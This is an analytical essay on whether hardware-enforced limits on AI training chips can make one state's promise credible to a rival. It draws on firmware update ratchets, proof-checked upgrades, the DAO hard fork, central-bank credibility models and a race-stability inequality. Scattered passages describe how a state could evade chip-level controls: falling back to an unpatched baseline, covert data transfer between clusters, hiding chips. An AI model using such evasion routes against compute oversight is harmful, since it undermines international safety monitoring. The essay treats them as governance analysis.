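Dyer, Femrite and colleagues (2024), in *Cryptographically Assured Information Flow*, describe a very small hardware mechanism that keeps a single secret and uses a few well-understood cryptographic functions. It identifies each protected program by the hash of its code, and combines that hash with the secret to produce the program's keys. Changing one instruction gives the program a different hash and different keys, so it can't read data that the device encrypted for the original version.

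This would prevent altered firmware on A's chips from being mistaken for the version B had examined. Dyer and colleagues prove that their guarantees hold even if an attacker runs other programs on the device. Their design resembles protected execution in existing processors, but it leaves digital signatures out of the permanent part because quantum computers may break current methods. Engineers can install new signature methods later as ordinary software. If A's chips had one method built in permanently and someone broke it, anyone could forge an update.

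But identifying a program doesn't restrict what it does. A core that enforced A's limit would have to contain all the counting and logging code, which is the code most likely to need repair.

A cruder limit would need less code. Petrie and colleagues discuss allowing chips to run freely in small clusters with little bandwidth to the outside. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, an isolated cluster of 1,000 chips would take almost eight years to reach 10²⁶ operations. Designers might get this simpler rule right the first time, but it would prevent A from doing much of the large-scale work that its promise allows. No chip on sale has a core that enforces either kind of training limit.

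### Baseline rulesets

The cluster limit is a proposed baseline ruleset, which a device falls back on when its current ruleset expires. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. Signers can change the rules above the baseline, but the owner can always run computations too small to be dangerous. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities could also permanently approve particular workloads, such as a common scientific simulation or a specific AI model with certain safeguards.

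The baseline protects the owner, but its permanence can harm B. Petrie and Aarne admit that engineers couldn't patch security flaws in a fallback version without the users' cooperation. Suppose A discovers a way to pass data secretly between its small clusters. The signers can block this in the normal firmware, but A can let that firmware expire and use the baseline, where the method still works. A has no reason to install a repair to the baseline. B should therefore judge A's promise by the loosest rules the chips could ever run.

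Permanent approval of a workload carries a similar risk. Petrie and colleagues warn that people may not learn how dangerous a model is until long after its release. They also worry that states might approve workloads for themselves and so undermine the international rules.

Choosing the level of the baseline is also difficult. A baseline that allows a great deal leaves the signers little to govern, while one that allows almost nothing gives the owner little protection. Aarne and Petrie expect baselines to be very hard to build into early flexHEG devices, though engineers might add them later.

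### Rules about future rules

Designers could restrict the content of future rulesets, as Dalrymple proposed, instead of fixing a baseline. Aarne and Petrie think this might persuade states to accept majority voting, since it would limit what the majority could do. But such restrictions are hard to word. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a requirement that no ruleset favour or disadvantage particular states. A chip can't test for this, because a rule against a certain type of processor may look neutral even if only one state uses that type.

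A ratchet is easier to build because the device only has to check that a rule has changed in the permitted direction. That direction determines whom the ratchet protects.

A ratchet that only lets rules loosen protects the owner. Aarne and Petrie point out that making updates voluntary has nearly the same effect, because the owner will decline any that it dislikes. Nobody could then use an update to make the chips report to a foreign government. They imagine using a loosening-only ratchet after a serious AI accident. New chips would start with a ban on all large workloads, and the signers would allow specific kinds as they learned which were safe.

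This kind of ratchet doesn't protect B, because an update could still raise A's limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷. The signers also couldn't force A to install a repair, or add a restriction when they discovered a new danger.

Rules that can only tighten protect B, because the signers can reduce A's limit to 10²⁵ but can never raise it again. However, a hostile coalition could tighten the rules until the owner's chips were useless. A mistake would also be permanent, and A would hesitate to lower its limit after an alarming experiment if it could never go back. A fixed range for the limit avoids some of these problems, because B can rely on the maximum and the owner can rely on the minimum. This works only if code outside the signers' control enforces both.

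Ratchets exist for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. On the blockchain Sui, a new program starts with a fairly permissive upgrade policy. Its developer can first restrict upgrades to adding new functions, then to changing only its dependencies on other programs, and can finally forbid them altogether. Trying to return to a looser policy produces an error. The Move Book's *Package Upgrades* explains that developers can also make upgrades subject to a timelock, a vote or several signatures.

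A could use a similar ratchet to give up its powers over the firmware in stages, as the code proved reliable. But Sui's categories don't separate repairs from changes of rule. The policy that allows only additions freezes existing code, so A could add functions but couldn't fix the counting routine. B would want A to be able to fix the routine but not add functions.

Looser policies check that an upgrade is compatible with the programs that use it, which isn't enough to make it safe. *Package Upgrades*, part of the documentation for Aptos, another blockchain, warns that even a compatible upgrade can have disastrous effects, such as making every function stop with an error. The compatibility check would miss this because it doesn't test what the functions do.

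### Updates that need a proof

A stronger check would require proof that the new code behaves as promised. *Specification is Law* (Antonino, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype of such a check for Ethereum smart contracts.

1. The developer writes a specification, a precise statement of what must always remain true and what each function must have done when it finishes.
2. A verification program tries to prove that the code meets the specification.
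3. A service called the trusted deployer installs the contract only if the proof succeeds.
4. The deployer tests every later upgrade against the same specification, which nobody can change.

One example is a simple wallet in which several people keep money. When someone withdraws an amount, the specification requires the wallet's total and that person's balance to fall by that amount, and everyone else's balance to stay the same. A faulty version sends the money before it reduces the balance, so a malicious program can request another withdrawal in between and empty the wallet. The verification program detects this fault. Thieves used a similar bug to take about $53 million worth of cryptocurrency from a contract called the DAO.

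Antonino and colleagues tested their prototype on contracts for two widely used kinds of digital token and called the results promising. For A's chips, the specification could limit each training run to 10²⁶ operations. Signers could then install a faster or more accurate counting routine, but not one that missed operations.

The signers would still control anything the specification left out, which might include the three-month delay on imported data. If so, they could strengthen the delay or remove it, so B can rely only on protections the specification includes.

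The method also protects B better than it protects the owner. Antonino and colleagues prove partial correctness, which covers only functions that finish successfully. A function that always stops with an error therefore satisfies the specification. Likewise, an update that made A's chips refuse all work would satisfy a specification that required only that no run exceed the limit. The owner would need a separate guarantee that permitted work still runs.

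If A operated the deployer, it could skip the test, so B would want the chips themselves to perform it. The signers could send a proof with each update for the permanent core to check, since checking a proof usually takes much less computing than finding one. The core would then have to contain both the specification and the proof checker, and a mistake in either would be permanent.

Maintaining proofs also takes a lot of work. *Formal specification of a security framework for smart contracts* (2020) notes that developers normally have to verify all the code again after each upgrade, which is slow and error-prone. It describes Cap9, a system that isolates the parts of a contract and limits what each one may do. A's chips could similarly prevent a module that reads temperatures from changing the operation count, so an update to that module would need less examination.

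B can use the earlier five-year example to estimate what share of harmful updates the check must stop. With repairs available, B could hold back only if the yearly chance of a harmful update was below about 2.4 percent. If independent signers would approve a harmful update in 10 percent of years, the check must stop about 76 percent of those updates. If A alone holds the key and would sign one in half of all years, the check must stop about 95 percent. Even a check that meets this standard may not be enough for B, because A can test drafts in private and sign only one that passes.

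## The view that credibility lies outside the device

Even if signers, delays, logs and proof checks all work, and no update can ever loosen the limit on A's chips, A could still build other chips. Someone may conclude from this that proponents of the strict view and designers of safeguards both overstate the importance of the update channel. On this view, whoever controls a device's surroundings can get around it, so B should ask what A would lose if others saw A break its promise.

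### Getting around a rule without amending it

Building unrestricted chips takes time, and A may not be able to do it alone. Aarne and Petrie note that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. They suggest that states could deliberately keep production spread out, so that no state or bloc could make chips by itself. That would strengthen A's promise without changing the chip.

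On the Ethereum blockchain, people got around a rule much faster. In June 2016, more than 3.6 million ether, the network's currency, was stolen from the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract. Blockchains treat completed transactions as final, and as Fortune (2016) explained, no authority could simply return the money. A group of friendly hackers recovered only part of it.

Then, on 20 July, most of the people who ran the network switched to software that moved about 12 million ether, including what the friendly hackers had secured, to a recovery contract where investors could claim it. This kind of change to the network is called a hard fork. In *Hard Fork Completed*, Ethereum co-founder Buterin (2016) reported that roughly 85 percent of miners, the operators who add new blocks, were working on the changed version.

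No single party could have carried out the fork alone. Five days before it, Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork* that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor any other single body could make the decision. Ether holders voted online, and over 85 percent of the votes supported the fork, according to *Ethereum Block 1,920,000*, a reference page on the block where the change took effect. Some miners rejected the fork because the bug was in the DAO and not in Ethereum. They kept the original chain going as Ethereum Classic, whose founding declaration defends its immutability. The foundation put its resources into the forked chain but said it had never opposed others, according to Buterin (2016) in *Onward from the Hard Fork*.

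People can therefore overturn a rule in code if enough of those who run the code want a different result. But the fork took a month, required a large majority, and was known to everyone in advance. Those who objected could also stay on the old chain. B has no such option, because A's old chips don't protect B once A has moved its work to new ones.

The economist James Forder makes a similar point about central bank laws in *The fallacies of central bank independence* (2022), arguing that incentives and constraints determine what a rule does, whatever its drafters intended. He cites the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, who wrote that Paul Volcker had more independence than his immediate predecessors because Presidents Carter and Reagan supported him. If that is right, the public learns little about the bank's independence from reading the statute, and B might learn equally little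 about A from reading the firmware.

### Keeping one promise so that people believe the next

Barro and Gordon asked whether a central bank might keep an unenforced rule so that people would believe it next time. In their model, people trust the bank's announced rule if last period's inflation matched their expectations. If the bank surprises them, they expect the discretionary rate, b/a, for one period and then trust the rule again.

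The bank compares two amounts. The temptation is what it gains now by breaking a rule of zero inflation, which is b²/(2a). The enforcement is what it loses next period, when people expect high inflation and get it. That loss is also b²/(2a), but the bank multiplies it by a discount factor, q, because it cares less about the future than the present. It keeps the rule only if

temptation ≤ enforcement.

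Since q is below 1, the enforcement is always too small, and nobody believes a promise of zero inflation. A less ambitious promise can work. If the rule allows inflation of π, the temptation is (a/2)(b/a − π)² and the enforcement is q(a/2)[(b/a)² − π²]. Both shrink as π rises, but the temptation shrinks faster. They are equal at

π = (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q),

which is the lowest inflation the bank can credibly promise. The table uses the earlier values of a = 0.5 and b = 2.

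| Discount factor, q | Lowest credible inflation | Cost in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.21% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.33% | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 2.67% | 1.78 |
| 0 | 4% | 4 |

A patient bank can get most of the benefit of a binding rule from its reputation alone. It can do even better if people distrust it for longer after a breach. A promise of zero inflation becomes credible once q exceeds about 0.62 if the distrust lasts two periods, and once q exceeds 0.5 if it never ends. Barro and Gordon could not say which length of punishment people would settle on.

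Barro and Gordon expected q to be low in wartime, when a government cares most about getting through the present, and so they expected more inflation then. They also considered a bank that learns each period how valuable surprise inflation would be. Under the best rule it can credibly follow, inflation is lower than people expected in quiet times, even if this causes a recession, and higher than they expected in emergencies. They describe the bank as investing in credibility and collecting the return when the bank needs it most. B could not accept such a rule, because it would let A depart from the limit in an emergency, when B most needs the limit to hold.

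### Declining to take advantage

McCallum doesn't think a bank needs the threat of punishment. In *How Should Central Banks Reduce Inflation?*, a comment on a paper by Mervyn King of the Bank of England, he accepts that central bankers feel the temptation. He suggests that the Federal Reserve would have preferred American unemployment of 4 to 4.5 percent to 5.5 to 6 percent, if this carried no risk of inflation. But a thoughtful central banker knows that people's expectations won't be wrong in the same direction year after year, so trying to exploit them is fruitless on average.

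Such a banker behaves as if the surprise, π − πᵉ, doesn't depend on what he chooses. In Barro and Gordon's formula, his choice then affects only the harm from inflation, (a/2)π², so he chooses zero inflation.

McCallum (2010) later explained in *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy* why some policymakers find restraint harder than others. Looser monetary policy raises output and employment within two or three months, but inflation follows only after a year or two. McCallum concludes that policy tends to be more inflationary the more impatient the policymaker is, and that a central bank needs considerable insulation from daily politics. Restraint may be a choice, but the bank's position affects how likely the bank is to choose it.

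McCallum's argument works for a central bank because the bank plays the same game every year and can't fool the public on average. A needs to fool B only once, so A's leaders could agree with everything he wrote about monetary policy and still sign the update.

### Who would punish A

Lohmann's model of a government that can override its central banker assumed that the government suffers a penalty for doing so. *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (Lohmann 2003) explains where the penalty comes from. A government can abolish an institution as easily as it created it, unless an audience is watching that can and will punish it. Voters can remove the government, unions can demand higher wages, and investors can move their money abroad.

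She compares two couples. In a restaurant, a man asks a woman how she would feel about marrying him. In a church, a couple say yes to a priest in front of their relatives. The second couple are more committed because they have an audience and nobody can dispute what they promised. In the same way, a politician can claim that a newspaper misquoted his promise of low inflation, but he can't pass off dismissing a central banker as a misunderstanding.

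A good audience also knows when to excuse a broken commitment. From 1973, Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, announced a target for the money supply every year and regularly missed it. It explained its reasons to bankers, unions and economists who understood them, and its reputation didn't suffer. Ordinary voters can impose a much larger penalty but are less able to tell a good excuse from a bad one. Lohmann thinks the Bundesbank worked well because it had several audiences that watched different things. Regional governments, for instance, paid little attention to inflation but closely guarded their right to appoint members of the bank's council.

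On this view, a chip can be useful even if it can't bind A. Signing an update that removes the limit is a deliberate act, and if the signature appears in a public log, A's ministers can't claim that B misunderstood them. Stokey notes that a reputation breaks down less often when outsiders can monitor the policy more closely.

A's audience is the weak point. Lohmann writes that audiences with the knowledge, the power and enough at stake to punish in this discriminating way "are not readily available in the international arena". Her example is the International Monetary Fund, which has a poor record of getting borrowers to keep their promises, partly because voters in its richer member states take little notice of it. A's own voters might welcome an update that put their country ahead. The states that supply A's chip factories could seriously hurt A by cutting it off, but only if they were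 willing to lose its business.

### Watching instead of forbidding

B is the audience with the most at stake, and it can punish A by racing. To know when to punish A, B needs to know what A is doing, but it doesn't need the chips to stop A. Aarne and Petrie call this a verification-based agreement. States put guarantee processors on a large share of their data-centre chips and use them to show that they are following agreed norms. If one state breaks the norms or stops providing evidence, the others retaliate, probably by dropping their own restraint.

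A could even hold the only signing key. It could then install firmware without the limit, but B would see the new ruleset in the next attestation and could respond.

A might try to hide some chips by claiming to have lost them. Aarne and Petrie suggest, as one remedy, making chips depend on operating licences, so that the missing ones stop working when their licences run out. That would restore some enforcement on the device, but only for chips that nobody admits to having.

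In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not currently verify rules about computing in data centres but could after a few years of intense work. This conclusion rests on pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms and efficient training across many small data centres. One approach to verification would need special hardware in each data centre, and a separate data centre that both sides had checked, where they could run tests without revealing secrets. B can use satellites and spies to learn roughly how much A is building, but it can't reliably learn what A's chips are computing that way.

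### When neither side wants to break away

Aarne and Petrie's model of the race gives a condition for such an agreement to last:

U(W) · (1 − P(doom)) · P(W|D) < 1.

The scale is the same as in the race between A and B, so staying in the agreement is worth 1. U(W) is the value of winning, P(doom) is the risk of catastrophe in an open race, and P(W|D) is the probability that the first state to defect wins if there is no catastrophe. The left-hand side is the expected value of defecting.

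With U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1, the first two factors multiply to 1.35, so the agreement is stable if P(W|D) is below 1/1.35, or 0.74. Defecting would make sense for A only if it thought its chance of winning was at least about three in four. The table lists the ceiling on P(W|D) for other values.

| Value of winning, U(W) | P(doom) of 5% | P(doom) of 10% | P(doom) of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
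| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

In the bottom row, even instant detection, which would put P(W|D) near 0.5, wouldn't keep two equal rivals in the agreement.

Much depends on the choice of 1.5. Aarne and Petrie say that U(W) would be between 2 and 10 for states that valued territory and resources in simple proportion to their amount, and near 1 for states content with what they have. Their figure falls between these, near the low end. Their 10 percent risk of catastrophe is better supported. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, the median respondent saw at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and the risk should be higher in an open race.

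If P(doom) is high enough, defecting is never worthwhile, even for a state that is certain to win. Aarne and Petrie put this threshold at 1/U(W), but their inequality gives 1 − 1/U(W). When U(W) is 1.5, the correct threshold is about 33 percent, while their formula gives about 67 percent. When U(W) is 4, the correct threshold is 75 percent, while their formula gives 25 percent.

They also acknowledge that a state would probably rather lose to a human rival than suffer a catastrophe. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the ceiling in the main example would fall from 0.74 to about 0.68.

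A state that is already ahead is harder to persuade to join. If A has an 80 percent chance of winning, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, so A would refuse. It would join if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 percent, or if B offered concessions that made the agreement worth more than 1.08.

### Why visible rules may last longer than enforced ones

The type of agreement matters mainly through P(W|D). If chips only report what they are doing, B can drop its own restraint on the day it detects A's defection, so A gains little by moving first. If chips enforce the rules, A has to find a way around them before it can defect, but B's chips are still locked when it does, and B may need a long time to free them. Aarne and Petrie therefore think a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable.

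Suppose P(W|D) is 0.55 when chips only report and 0.8 when A has secretly learned to disable the enforcement. Given the other values, defecting is worth 0.74 to A in the first case and 1.08 in the second. A would therefore stay in the reporting-only agreement, which it was free to leave, but defect from the one whose chips were meant to prevent defection.

This comparison leaves out how likely A is to find a way around the enforcement. A can't defect until it finds one, however much it wants to. If U(W) were 2.5, defecting from a verification-based agreement would be worth 2.5 × 0.9 × 0.55, or about 1.24, and A would defect at once. Enforced rules would still restrain it. In the base case, B could rely on those rules for five years if A had less than about a 4.4 percent chance each year of getting around them.

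A verification-based agreement could also collapse suddenly. Both sides would have huge numbers of unrestricted chips, and one defection could start a race that used all of them. Aarne and Petrie point out that fear of such a race might itself discourage defection.

They accept that enforced rules would do better if a brief violation could cause catastrophic damage or give a decisive advantage before anyone else could respond. They argue that with almost instant verification, A would need to succeed within hours, which they did not find particularly plausible in April 2025. That seems too reassuring, because B could detect the update within hours and still need months to respond. P(W|D) stays near 0.5 only if B keeps its own program ready to start.

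### When one violation is enough

Reputation restrains A by making it fear the later consequences of a violation, so it is weakest when a single violation could settle the future in A's favour. Barro (1986) acknowledges in *Reputation and monetary policy* that a known last period would undo his and Gordon's result, just as it undid A's limit earlier. Winning the race would be such a last period for A, even if nobody knew its date in advance.

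Suppose state A gains 1 immediately by breaking its promise, but loses 0.5 every year afterward because other states distrust it. If A's annual discount factor is 0.9, the present value of those losses is 0.5 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9), or 4.5, so A keeps its promise. Now suppose the violation has a probability w of putting A so far ahead that other states' distrust can't hurt it. The expected loss falls to 4.5 × (1 − w), and A breaks its promise if w is above 0.78. But a lead that large would also raise the immediate gain. If the gain is 3, A breaks its promise if w is above one third.

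Audience costs fail in the same circumstances, since suppliers may be reluctant to cut off the new dominant power. Seeing A's conduct more clearly wouldn't help B much either if B couldn't stop A from winning.

People propose hardware enforcement for this case. It can work even if A has nothing to fear afterwards, because A can't complete the larger run. A can still escape by building other chips, but that might take years, and B could respond in the meantime unless A hid its factories. But if A's own government signed an update, it could free every chip A already has in the time the update takes to install.
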